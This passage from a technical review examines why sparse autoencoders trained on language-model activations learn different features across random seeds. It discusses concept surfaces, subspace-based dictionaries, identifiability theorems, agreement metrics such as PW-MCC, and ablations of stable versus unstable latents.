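Bhalla and colleagues next trained 25 SAEs of five designs on Llama's activations, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents each. They kept the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance, then reconstructed each surface by adding latents one at a time. The reconstruction kept improving well beyond the number of latents that capture would need, which they interpret as dilution. On the surface for years, some latents fired on every tenth year, tracking the last digit, while others tracked the decade.

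Bhalla and colleagues found that different SAEs agreed only weakly in their decoder directions and in their activations on random text. The SAEs agreed strongly when the comparison was limited to points from one known surface. This fits the view that the surface is what the dictionaries share. But some of this agreement was guaranteed because, as Bhalla and colleagues note, an SAE that reconstructs the points well has to preserve their arrangement. They also compared SAEs of different designs and did not retrain one design with new seeds, so they did not directly test their geometric explanation of seed dependence.

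### Finding the latents that cover one surface

If surfaces are the units, researchers have to work out which latents belong to the same one. Similar decoder directions are a poor guide, since latents that span a plane can be perpendicular and latents on opposite sides of a circle can point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues look instead at which latents fire together, using the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets. Let $s_i$ be 1 if latent $i$ is active and −1 if it is not. The model gives each pattern of activity a probability

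$$p(\mathbf{s}) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}\,s_i s_j+\sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures whether two latents tend to fire together or separately, after accounting for the other latents. For example, two latents that both respond to the topic of a text may be correlated without being directly coupled. Capture should produce positive couplings within a group, because all the latents in the group fire at every point. Shattering should produce negative couplings, because different latents fire at different points, and dilution should produce a mixture. The method therefore groups latents by the strength of their couplings, regardless of sign.

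Bhalla and colleagues first tried it on synthetic data. They built 48 surfaces, six versions each of eight shapes such as circles, spheres and helices, and placed them in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was a sum of points from four surfaces. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million such points, with $k$ from 3 to 25. Capture peaked near $k=4$ but must have been incomplete even there, because most of the shapes span two to four dimensions and four latents are too few to span four surfaces at once. At higher $k$ the SAEs moved into dilution. The couplings still separated the surfaces, most clearly at $k$ between about 8 and 16, and decoding each group of latents separately reproduced the original shapes.

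On one of the Llama SAEs, the method found groups for temperature, colour and political leaning without being given those concepts. It also found a group that nobody had specified in advance, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is.

The evidence that Ising couplings are the right measure is thin. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures on only nine latents, three for each of three surfaces. A simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active given that another is, did about as well as Ising couplings. The method also works worst under dilution, where the mixed couplings give no clear groups, and they found real SAEs in that condition. They call this kind of analysis "a workaround, not a solution".

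### The region that unstable latents share

Gerasimov and colleagues tested the link to seed dependence more directly with their 96 GPT-2 dictionaries. They asked whether unstable latents, which almost never reappear individually, at least occupy the same part of activation space in every run.

They first measured how many dimensions the latents fill. The singular values $\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\dots$ of a set of vectors measure how far the set extends along successive perpendicular directions. Dividing each by their sum gives shares $p_k$, and the effective rank is

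$$\mathrm{ER}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big).$$

A set that extends equally along ten directions and not at all along others has an effective rank of 10. The effective rank of unstable latents was 0.59 to 0.65 of the full dimension, depending on how strictly "unstable" was defined, compared with 0.80 to 0.81 for stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues compared sets of equal size, so the difference is not due to having fewer unstable latents.

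They then found that the main directions of one run's unstable latents captured nearly as much of another run's unstable latents as that run's own main directions did. A linear classifier trained on one seed to recognise unstable latents by their decoder direction worked almost as well on a new seed. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.73 for latents that never reappeared. If a tenth of latents were unstable, labelling every latent as unstable would score 0.18.

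Unstable latents from different runs favour the same region, so seed dependence is not pure noise. But this region is very large, with an effective rank of 0.59 to 0.65, or about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for stable latents. A random 500-dimensional subspace would capture about 65% of an average vector's squared length, and Gerasimov and colleagues report no random baseline for this comparison.

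The concept-manifold account more specifically requires many small subspaces that each recur from run to run. Hundreds of small planes could together fill a region of 500 dimensions, but so could latents with no such organisation. A sharper test would check, for each unstable latent, whether two or three latents from another run can reconstruct it. It is also unclear whether these latents concern the kinds of concept for which researchers have found surfaces. Their automatic explanations often describe spelling, such as the letters "Tor" at the start of a word, and seldom anything like a calendar or a colour wheel.

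Gerasimov and colleagues used the synthetic data described earlier to show that shared subspaces can cause instability. Each activation was the sum of eight directions, at equal strength, in a 32-dimensional space. SAEs reliably recovered 80 directions but not the 20 confined to one plane. The latents for those 20 matched the true directions poorly, but the subspaces they spanned were more similar across seeds than expected by chance. The same difference between the two groups appeared when the researchers changed the dimension of the shared subspace and the number of active directions.

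Rotation within the plane can't fully explain this result. If each run had placed even five latents at random angles in the plane, a given direction there would have had a match at 0.7 about 77% of the time, and with 20 latents, over 99% of the time. The observed rate was about 25%, which suggests that many of the learned latents pointed partly out of the plane. In that case the SAEs did not recover the subspace exactly either.

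The experiment also leaves unclear whether the natural units are the plane or the 20 directions within it that the researchers used to generate the data. In a further test, they took activations with exactly one active unstable latent, added that latent's contribution back to the reconstruction error, and clustered the results. The cluster centres were closer to the 20 true directions than the SAE's latents were, so the data contained information about the individual directions that the SAEs had missed. However, this was a diagnostic for a case where the researchers knew how many directions to look for, and putting the improved directions back into the SAE did not improve its reconstruction.

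Gerasimov and colleagues use a synthetic model to show that a shared low-dimensional subspace is enough to make latents unstable. They say the result doesn't prove that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

### Choosing subspaces instead of directions

If training recovers subspaces more reliably than directions, an SAE could learn subspaces from the start. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, divide the dictionary into blocks of several directions and limit the number of active blocks. Within an active block, the coordinates can take any values, positive or negative. The sparsity rule depends only on the length of a block's coordinate vector $\mathbf{z}_g$, so it is unaffected by a rotation $\mathbf{Q}$ of the block's directions $\mathbf{D}_g$:

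$$\mathbf{z}_g\mathbf{D}_g=(\mathbf{z}_g\mathbf{Q}^\top)(\mathbf{Q}\mathbf{D}_g).$$

Here the unit is the subspace itself, so the choice of axes, which was a problem in the three-vector example, has no effect. On synthetic sums of surfaces, single blocks explained 93% to 97% of the variance in each surface's contribution, compared with about 53% for the matching units of a TopK SAE. This is a best case, because the synthetic data followed the model that the block design assumes. In the image classifier InceptionV1, the method showed that the neurons in a well-known family, each detecting curves at a particular orientation, all read from one continuous surface of curves.

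Researchers still have to choose the block size. They can't use reconstruction error to do this, because larger blocks always reconstruct better. Fel and colleagues choose the size that minimizes description length, the amount of information needed to record the activations to a given accuracy. In DINOv3, an image model, this gave concepts of typically two to four dimensions. The criterion is principled, but it sets one block size for a whole dictionary whose concepts differ in dimension.

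Dalili and Mahdavi fix the group size at six for GPT-2 Small and add a penalty meant to shrink groups with too many dimensions. In synthetic data with known answers, the penalty worked only partly, reducing the effective rank of groups for one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2. Group size also affects the results on GPT-2. For families of concepts, such as countries or animals, they measured absorption, which is how much other units contribute when a family's main units do not fully account for its representation. Average absorption was 23.9% with groups of six and 43.4% with groups of two, close to the 46.4% of the best ordinary SAE.

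Seed dependence may return if a group has more dimensions than its concept needs. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) proves a related result for another kind of representation learning. When the representation has more dimensions than the data support, every optimal solution contains the supported subspace plus arbitrary extra directions. By analogy, the spare dimensions of an oversized group could differ from run to run unless a penalty removes them.

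Deciding where to divide subspaces raises the same problem as the coloured shapes. Suppose colour and shape each occupy a separate plane, and both are present with strength 1. A penalty on the length of each block's coordinates totals 2 for two separate blocks and $\sqrt{2}$ for one four-dimensional block containing both planes, which matches the penalties for separate and combined latents. The combined block also hides the boundary between the planes, because a rotation inside it can mix them freely.

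Dalili and Mahdavi's dictionaries show both merging and splitting. One six-dimensional group in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own part of the subspace. This could be one calendar concept or four concepts that share a group. In Mistral 7B, they selected eight groups that respond to month names, and two of these account for 67% of the activity on those names. The months are still spread over more than one group, but far less widely than in an ordinary SAE, where the top 12 of 77 latents that respond to month names account for 28%.

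Dalili and Mahdavi prove that groups recover the right subspace in the simplest case, where there is only one concept and its points are spread evenly in all directions of its subspace. Every best solution then uses one group that spans exactly that subspace. The proof doesn't extend to several concepts present at once, where the encoder also has to select the right groups. A direct test would train the same block design from many seeds and check whether the same small subspaces return more often than single latents do. Dalili and Mahdavi's main comparison on GPT-2 covers three seeds, but it reports how much the scores vary, and those could stay the same even if every run divided the activations into different groups.

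## The view that a real basis exists and training recovers it imperfectly

Researchers in signal processing have proved that dictionary learning, the problem SAEs try to solve, has only one solution under certain conditions. If a network's activations meet those conditions, there is a real basis to find, and two SAEs that learn different features are both imperfect estimates of it. Training runs may stop at poor local optima, or the SAE design may be unable to represent the right answer, and researchers could in principle fix both problems. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) defends this more hopeful position against the pragmatic view of Paulo and Belrose. It argues that high agreement between runs is attainable and that researchers should report it alongside reconstruction and sparsity.

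### When sparse sums have a unique solution

Suppose that every activation is an exact sum $\mathbf{x}=\mathbf{D}\mathbf{z}$. The columns of $\mathbf{D}$ are directions of length 1, and the code $\mathbf{z}$ lists their strengths, at most $k$ of which are non-zero. The code for a given activation is unique if the dictionary meets what mathematicians call the spark condition. For any two codes with at most $k$ non-zero entries,

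$$\mathbf{D}\mathbf{z}=\mathbf{D}\mathbf{z}' \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbf{z}=\mathbf{z}'.$$

The difference between two such codes has at most $2k$ non-zero entries, so the condition holds exactly when every set of $2k$ directions is linearly independent. The three directions at 120° in a plane meet it for $k=1$ but not for $k=2$, because they sum to zero. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, well above the 128 directions that must be independent at a time when $k=64$.

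The spark condition helps explain the synthetic experiment in which SAEs recovered 80 directions but not the 20 that shared a plane. Each activation was a sum of eight directions, so the condition requires every set of 16 directions to be linearly independent, but any three directions in a plane are dependent. The theory therefore gives no guarantee for those 20 directions.

Nobody can check every set of $2k$ directions in a large dictionary, so theorists look for simpler conditions that imply the same thing. One is incoherence, which requires that no two directions overlap much. If the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions is $\mu$, codes are unique whenever

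$$k<\tfrac12\Big(1+\frac1\mu\Big).$$

This is too strict for SAEs. Any set of 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions includes a pair with a similarity of at least 0.033, so the formula can't cover more than 15 active latents. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained SAEs of this size with 40 active latents.

A weaker condition, restricted isometry, concerns groups of directions instead of pairs. It requires that the dictionary roughly preserves the length of every sparse code:

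$$(1-\delta)\|\mathbf{z}\|^2\le\|\mathbf{D}\mathbf{z}\|^2\le(1+\delta)\|\mathbf{z}\|^2 .$$

If this holds with $\delta<1$ for all codes with up to $2k$ non-zero entries, two different $k$-sparse codes cannot give the same activation, because their difference would have a positive length but a reconstruction of length zero. If two $k$-sparse codes each reconstruct an activation with an error no longer than $\varepsilon$, the distance between them is at most $2\varepsilon/\sqrt{1-\delta}$.

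This bound is weak when errors are as large as those of real SAEs. Nelson and colleagues scaled activations from Pythia 160M to length 1, and their TopK SAE reconstructed them with a mean squared error of 0.166, which corresponds to an error length of about 0.41. Even for a perfect dictionary with $\delta=0$, two codes could then differ by 0.82, which is more than half the distance of 1.41 between two codes of length 1 with no active latents in common.

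These conditions concern the codes for a known dictionary, but for the dictionary to be unique, the data must also vary enough. Nelson and colleagues require that for each direction, there can be two inputs that share only that direction, and that the strengths of the active directions vary freely. The coloured shapes meet the first requirement, since a blue square and a blue triangle share only "blue". They fail the second because every colour and shape has strength 1, which is why shifting the colours by $\mathbf{v}$ and the shapes by $-\mathbf{v}$ left every input unchanged. If the colour had strength $a$ and the shape had strength $b$, the same shift would change the sum by $(a-b)\mathbf{v}$, and the data would rule it out.

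Song and colleagues rely on a theorem by Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer. If two dictionaries of $m$ directions meet the spark condition and both exactly reconstruct a suitable set of activations, they are identical except for the order and scale of their directions. The set used in the theorem contains $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ activations, where $k$ is the number of active directions. That is 940,800 activations for 16 directions with three active, and more than $10^{190}$ for 4,096 directions with 40 active. Smaller sets may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

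Song and colleagues' theorem, like that of Peng and colleagues, assumes much of what is in dispute. A TopK SAE always produces sparse codes, but this doesn't mean the network's activations are sparse sums. Song and colleagues say that researchers can measure reconstruction error but can't verify from a finite sample whether the data are varied enough. Their 2025 preprint, *Position*, claimed that TopK training directly optimises for the theorem's prerequisites. The 2026 version presents these prerequisites only as sufficient conditions and treats agreement on real activations as empirical evidence, not as a consequence of the theorem.

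A unique solution is also of little use if training doesn't reach it. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) analyses a training method that adjusts each latent's bias so that the latent fires, but not too often. It proves that this method recovers all the true directions if the activations are sparse, non-negative sums that meet the paper's statistical assumptions. It also tests an extended version on language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and reports more consistent latents than with TopK. The proof guarantees more than a uniqueness theorem does, but it too depends on assumptions about the data that nobody has verified for a language model.

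### Song and colleagues' measure of agreement

To measure agreement, Song and colleagues pair the latents of two dictionaries one-to-one and average the absolute cosine similarities of the pairs. They call the result the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC:

$$\text{PW-MCC}(\mathbf{A},\mathbf{A}')=\frac1m\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{|\mathbf{a}_i\cdot\mathbf{a}'_{\pi(i)}|}{\|\mathbf{a}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{a}'_{\pi(i)}\|}.$$

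Here $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings of the $m$ latents. The absolute value makes a direction and its opposite count as a perfect match. That suits the theorem, which allows negative strengths, but in an SAE with only positive activations, two latents with opposite directions fire on different inputs.

In synthetic data, the true dictionary is known, so the formula that measures agreement between runs can also compare a learned dictionary with the true one. Song and colleagues generated 50,000 points in eight dimensions, each a sum of three out of 16 random directions, and trained SAEs with exactly 16 latents. TopK SAEs scored 0.97 against the truth and L1 SAEs scored 0.63. The L1 score is close to chance, because two random sets of 16 directions in eight dimensions score about 0.6. The theorem can't explain how well the TopK SAEs did, because the suitable set it requires would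 need almost 19 times as many points. During training, agreement between runs rose and fell with the score against the truth, so Song and colleagues propose using that agreement as a substitute when the truth is unknown.

They then gave the SAEs the wrong number of latents. With 160 latents for 80 true directions, the score against the true directions was 0.95, but the score between runs was only 0.77. The first score includes only the best 80 latents, while the second includes all 160, and the data don't determine what the extra 80 should be. With 80 latents for 800 true directions, the scores were 0.75 and 0.60.

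When some of the 800 directions were much more common than others, the common ones got a larger share of the latents than their frequency alone would predict. A group of directions that occurred twice as often as another received about 2.5 times as many latents. Too few latents were left for all the rare directions, and different runs recovered different ones. The real-basis view can therefore explain why rare latents tend to be less reproducible. The network could have a definite direction for each rare feature, and the seed would determine which of them get a latent.

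The main test on a real model used layer 8 of Pythia 160M, with 16,384 latents and 500 million training tokens. TopK SAEs reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80. Song and colleagues tried several settings for each SAE design and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC, so 0.80 is what an SAE can reach when tuned for agreement rather than a typical score. Similarity also varied widely across latents. The 127 rarest, which fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens, averaged 0.51, while the 33 most frequent averaged 0.96.

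Paired latents that pointed in similar directions usually had similar meanings. Song and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity of each pair's automatic explanations from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.58, which made up 83% of the dictionary, averaged 8.3. Pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7.

In Song and colleagues' experiments, L1 SAEs agreed less across seeds than TopK SAEs, whereas on GPT-2 they were far more stable. Many latents in Song and colleagues' L1 dictionaries almost never fired, which lowered their average agreement. These conflicting results are a reason not to attribute seed dependence to one sparsity rule.

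### Stable directions with unstable codes

All these measures compare directions, but researchers usually cite a latent because it was active on some input. In Theorem 3.2, Nelson and colleagues construct a dictionary that two SAEs can share while still activating different latents on the same input.

For example, a dictionary in the plane could contain the perpendicular directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, along with $(1,0.5)$ and $(0.5,1)$, both rescaled to length 1. The point $(1,1)$ is the sum of the first two, each with strength 1, and also the sum of the last two, each with strength 0.745. Both codes use two latents and reconstruct the point perfectly, so an SAE with $k=2$ could use either. The theorem establishes only that such dictionaries exist. The one in the proof is extreme because all its directions lie in a $k$-dimensional subspace, and the extent of this problem in real SAEs has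 to be measured.

Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on layer 12 of Pythia 160M. They paired the latents of two runs by direction, then divided the number of latents active in both runs by the number active in at least one. For TopK SAEs this overlap was 0.398, so about 23 of the 40 latents active in each run were shared, even though the paired directions had an average similarity of 0.81.

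They attribute the disagreement to three properties of SAEs and change each in turn. Standard SAEs allow only positive activations, so they may need separate latents for a direction and its opposite. AbsTopK, which other researchers had introduced, keeps the $k$ activations largest in absolute value and lets them be negative.

The next change concerns latents that overlap too much. Restricted isometry is infeasible to check for every possible set of latents, so Nelson and colleagues require it only for the union of the active sets of any two inputs that actually occur. They call this approximate restricted isometry. For a set $S$ of latents, they measure the violation by

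$$\mathcal{R}(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\ne j\,\in S}(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j)^2,$$

which adds up each latent's squared overlaps with the others and averages over the set. An SAE with AbsTopK and a penalty on this quantity is their identifiable SAE, or iSAE. In practice they compute the penalty for the 80 latents that respond most strongly to an input. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions it would be about 0.10. It was 0.183 for the TopK SAE and 0.114 for the iSAE, so the penalty removed most of the excess overlap.

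The last change is to the encoder. A standard encoder computes all activations in one step, which is often too crude to find the best sparse code, so the iSAE-ME refines the code over five steps.

| SAE | Synthetic: similarity of directions | Synthetic: overlap of active latents | Pythia: similarity of directions | Pythia: overlap of active latents | Pythia: squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
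| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| AbsTopK | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| iSAE | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

On synthetic data with 4,096 random directions, the complete set of changes recovers nearly all of them. The comparison puts TopK at a disadvantage, though, because the true strengths could be negative. A TopK SAE would have needed 8,192 latents to cover every direction and its opposite, but it had only 4,096.

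The results on Pythia are much more mixed. Allowing negative activations raised the overlap from about 23 latents in common to about 31. Adding the penalty lowered it to about 28, although the same penalty raised the overlap from 0.524 to 0.585 on the image model DINOv2. The multistep encoder gave the lowest reconstruction error but also the least overlap, with about 22 latents in common, though the distance between its two codes was still smaller than with TopK. Neither version of the iSAE improved both reconstruction error and overlap.

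Nelson and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.6 that two SAEs have nearly the same dictionaries and codes if both satisfy approximate restricted isometry, their data vary enough and their errors are small. The disagreement shrinks to zero as the error does. After the paper was accepted, they checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They found that their original assumption about varying strengths was too weak and replaced it.

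The iSAE-ME showed the opposite pattern on real activations, with less error and less agreement. Nelson and colleagues conclude that the main remaining obstacle is optimisation. They may be right, but an SAE with an error of 0.148 may be too inaccurate for the theorem to be informative. In that case, the result would also fit activations that have no unique sparse description.

### Other changes that raise agreement

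Penalising large weights is a standard way to stabilise the solution to an underdetermined problem. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* applies an L2 penalty, the sum of the squared weights, to TopK SAEs for Pythia 70M. The share of live latents that passed Paulo and Belrose's strict test rose from under 2% to about 35%.

However, at $k=40$ the penalty also reduced the number of live latents from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of shared latents still rose, from fewer than 330 to about 600, but by much less than the percentages suggest. The researchers suspect that most of the benefit comes from the smaller effective width, but they did not compare the result with an ordinary SAE of about 1,700 latents. Before the penalty, the average best similarity between runs was at most 0.32, far below what other groups found for TopK SAEs, so other settings might have closed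 some of the gap.

*Aligned Training* instead links each latent's encoder vector to its decoder direction. If an activation consists of one feature with strength $a$ and direction $\mathbf{d}$, the latent's encoder vector $\mathbf{w}$ has to return $a$, so $\mathbf{w}\cdot a\mathbf{d}=a$ and the inner product $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}$ must be 1. Ordinary training does not enforce this, and in many latents the two vectors are almost perpendicular. The method builds the constraint into the encoder by setting

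$$\mathbf{w}_i=\mathbf{a}_i+\frac{1-\mathbf{a}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_i}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\|^2}\,\mathbf{d}_i,$$

where training can change $\mathbf{a}_i$ freely. This leaves fewer ways for the two vectors to drift apart. In SAEs with 4,096 latents, it cut the share of dead latents from about 20% to almost none. With 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B, two aligned runs agreed better than two ordinary runs throughout training, and the aligned SAEs also generally reconstructed activations better.

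This suggests that some seed dependence comes from unnecessary freedom. In ordinary SAEs, latents with a higher inner product were more likely to have a close match in another dictionary (correlation 0.65). That correlation would account for about 42% of the variation in match quality, so most of the variation has other sources.

A third approach combines several runs because single runs are noisy. Gerasimov and colleagues built dictionaries by pooling the latents most likely to reappear. With only a modest number of source SAEs, stable latents dominated the pooled dictionary, which reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE and did about as well on standard interpretability benchmarks. That stability is expected because they selected for it, but the small loss shows that little reconstruction quality depends on the latents they left out.

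Pooling is also limited because it needs several trained SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues note that it doesn't show that a single training run could be equally stable without a tradeoff. When they continued to train a pooled dictionary, some of its latents moved towards directions that were less likely to reappear. The training objective rewards only reconstruction and sparsity, so these less stable directions apparently help with reconstruction and are harder to dismiss as failed estimates.

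### What longer training leaves unresolved

Stopping training too early seems to explain only part of the disagreement between runs. Gerasimov and colleagues trained their main GPT-2 SAEs on amounts of data ranging from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable latents fell quickly at first, then levelled off. It was 9.8% at 1 billion tokens and about 8% at 10 billion, which is about 1,300 latents in a dictionary of 16,384. The share of stable latents kept growing, but more and more slowly.

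The plateau rules out short training as the whole explanation, but a real basis could still exist. A run that has settled into a poor local optimum stays there however long training continues. The unstable latents could also be competing for rare features, as in Song and colleagues' synthetic data, or lie in a small subspace where sparsity doesn't determine the directions. The plateau alone can't distinguish between these explanations, which need different remedies.

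Thomas Fel and other researchers proposed archetypal SAEs in 2025 as a stronger remedy. Each dictionary direction has to be a weighted average of fixed reference points, which are the centres of clusters of activations. A relaxed version allows small departures from these averages. The researchers reported much more stable dictionaries and attributed the improvement to the constraint.

*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) attributes that stability to the starting point. Every archetypal run started with the same cluster centres as its dictionary, so the dictionaries were identical before training. Brzozowski and Chung, who also developed aligned training, distinguish stability (agreement at the end of training) from stabilisation (convergence from different starting points), and only stabilisation shows that the data constrain the dictionary.

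Two archetypal SAEs trained on layer 6 of Pythia 160M from different random starts became more similar during training. The distance between them, measured as one minus the average best cosine similarity, fell from 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens. For ordinary TopK SAEs it fell to 0.17, so the archetypal constraint slowed convergence in this setting.

In a separate experiment, they initialized ordinary TopK SAEs with the same cluster centres in every run. The distance between runs, now measured with one-to-one pairing, was 0.112, compared with 0.170 for archetypal SAEs and 0.200 for TopK SAEs with random starts. The shared start alone therefore produced more agreement than the full archetypal method. It also reduced reconstruction quality less, since the TopK SAEs with the shared start explained 91% of the variance and the archetypal SAEs explained 76%.

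Brzozowski and Chung also found that raw activations have a large common component, which makes all the cluster centres point in similar directions. The average cosine similarity between two different centres was 0.36, and subtracting the mean activation reduced it to almost zero. Without this subtraction, any method that keeps its dictionary near the centres looks more stable than it is.

The experiments cover one language-model layer and one class of images, with no search for better settings, so archetypal SAEs might do better elsewhere. The results also include some of the better evidence that training imperfectly recovers a real basis, although they seem to count against that view. Ordinary TopK SAEs began with unrelated directions but ended with directions close to one another's. This similarity must come from the activations and the training objective, because the SAEs shared nothing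 else except the order of the data.

Most seed experiments, including those of Song and colleagues, keep the order of the data fixed, so their results may understate how much two independent training runs would differ.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Suppose a true direction $\mathbf{d}$ exists and each run returns an estimate $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$. The average squared error has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat{\mathbf{d}}-\mathbf{d}\|^2=\big\|\mathbb{E}[\hat{\mathbf{d}}]-\mathbf{d}\big\|^2+\mathbb{E}\big\|\hat{\mathbf{d}}-\mathbb{E}[\hat{\mathbf{d}}]\big\|^2 .$$

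The estimates have two kinds of error: an error that all runs share, and the scatter of the estimates around their average. Retraining with new seeds reveals only the scatter, no matter how many seeds are used.

Feature absorption is an error of this kind. In Chanin and colleagues' four-feature experiment, merging two features into one latent lowers the training loss, so every run that reaches the optimum makes the same mistake. Two such runs would have a PW-MCC of 1 with each other but would score 0.93 against the true directions, because the merged latent has a similarity of only 0.71 with the rarer feature, which it should represent alone. Song and colleagues describe PW-MCC as a practical lower bound on agreement with the truth, and it was one in their synthetic data, but here it is higher than the true score. They also warn that consistent latents can still give unfaithful explanations.

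Runs can even agree on the correct dictionary and still give the same wrong feature activations. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse a simple SAE whose decoder is the transpose of its encoder matrix. They prove that the true directions are an optimal solution under certain geometric assumptions, and the only one when features are so sparse that almost every input has at most one active. With denser features, the SAE's feature activations are wrong.

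One of their examples uses three features at 120° in a plane, with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE has the right directions, but its activations are 0.3, 0 and 0, so it misses two of the three features. A better encoder would not recover them fully either, because strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce the same activation vector with fewer features. Every run with this dictionary would give the same wrong code for this input.

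### Seed dependence, width dependence and noise

Optimisation noise can explain a good part of the disagreement between seeds. Dictionaries trained from different random starts become more similar during training, longer runs agree more, and a constraint that removes unneeded degrees of freedom from the encoder raises agreement further. None of this would happen if the activations did not constrain the dictionary at all. But noise is only one possible explanation for the latents that remain unstable after 10 billion tokens.

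A sharper test would compare runs that differ only in their seed. If they disagree because some are stuck in worse optima, the runs with the lowest loss should agree with each other more than the rest do. If the lowest-loss runs disagree just as much, the loss has several equally good solutions, and a better optimiser wouldn't make the runs agree.

Even a perfect optimiser can return different directions when the width changes, as in the coloured shapes example, so noise cannot explain width dependence in the same way. Someone who believes in a real basis has to attribute width dependence to limited capacity or a flawed objective. Limited capacity explains some of it well, because when a network has far more features than the dictionary has latents, a wider dictionary has room for rarer features.

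If that account is right, agreement between seeds on a real model should peak when the number of latents is near the number of true directions, provided that researchers train wide enough dictionaries and adjust the training to match. In Song and colleagues' synthetic data, runs agreed best when the two numbers were equal. Nobody has consistently found such a peak in real models. When Gerasimov and colleagues compared widths, the unstable share rose at some layers and fell at others, but all of those widths could still be far below the true number.

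If limited capacity explains the imperfect recovery, a wider dictionary should also keep the directions a narrower one found. But in the comparison by Peng and colleagues, many directions in the narrowest dictionary recurred with a new seed yet did not persist at every larger width. Noise in the wider dictionaries may account for some of these disappearances, since a direction missed at a single width counts as not persisting. The rest would have to come from a training objective that favors replacing correct directions with combinations that have a lower training loss once the dictionary has room for them. In that case the real basis would still exist, but recovering it would require a different objective, not just more seeds or more training.

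## What recurring latents do in the network

A latent that recurs in nearly every run must reflect something in the activations, but the network may not use it. The four readings differ most on whether it does. If a real basis exists and training recovers it imperfectly, the recurring latents should be the variables that later layers use. On the pragmatic view, they may only be the easiest way to compress the activations. On the subspace view, the latents that fail to recur also matter, but only as groups.

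### Removing stable and unstable latents

Gerasimov and colleagues tested which latents matter by switching off random sets of them in a GPT-2 SAE. They measured how much explained variance fell. They also put the damaged reconstruction back into GPT-2 at layer 7 and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token.

Stable latents are active on about 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on about 0.18%. To compensate, the researchers compared switching off N stable latents with switching off 4N unstable ones, which removes about 1.6 times as many activations. Removing the unstable latents barely changed the explained variance and raised the prediction loss only modestly. Removing the stable latents worsened both measures much more.

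The test matches stable and unstable latents on how often they fire but not on how strongly. Stable latents reach high activations more often, so switching one off tends to change the activation vector more. A larger change would probably hurt predictions whether or not later layers use that direction. Removing equal amounts of variance would make the comparison fairer. Averaging over ordinary text also hides the effects of latents that matter a lot on rare inputs.

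Stable and unstable latents also differ in content. Among latents with reasonably accurate automatic explanations, the word "substring" appears in 38.9% of explanations for unstable latents and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4.1% for unstable latents and 32.0% for stable ones. For example, one unstable latent responds to words containing "cran", and one stable latent responds to "no longer" and similar negations. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable from their explanations alone and was right in 88 of 100 cases.

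GPT-2 still has to track fragments of words to complete them, and English has far more fragments than a dictionary of 16,384 latents can list. Each run may store a different selection of the fragments that the network actually represents. The real-basis view explains rare latents in general the same way.

### Why crowded latents recur

*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* offers a clue to what makes a latent recur. Besides the combined classifier, which scored 0.869, the researchers tested each of its six statistics alone, on SAEs with 8,192 latents trained on Pythia 70M:

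| Statistic | What it measures | AUROC alone |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour crowding | Average similarity to the ten nearest latents in the same dictionary | 0.816 |
| Reconstruction contribution | Increase in error without the latent, when it is active | 0.802 |
| Mean activation | Average strength when active | 0.780 |
| Encoder norm | Length of the encoder vector | 0.614 |
| Activation frequency | Share of tokens on which it is active | 0.610 |
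| Encoder bias | The latent's offset, which affects how easily it fires | 0.545 |

Frequency predicts which latents recur only slightly better than guessing, which would score 0.5. Reconstruction contribution predicts it much better, which fits the masking test. Training reliably finds the directions that lower the loss a lot each time they are active.

Latents with close neighbours recurred more often than isolated ones. This surprised the researchers, who had expected that every run would have to learn an isolated direction, while latents in a crowded region would be free to rotate.

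The matches between latents from different runs are mostly genuine, at least in these TopK SAEs. A densely covered subspace can offer a close match by accident after any rotation, so the test is whether matched latents also fire together. For stable latents, the median correlation between a latent's activations and those of its counterpart in another run was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. In the most crowded tenth of the dictionary, the correlation with the counterpart was 0.95.

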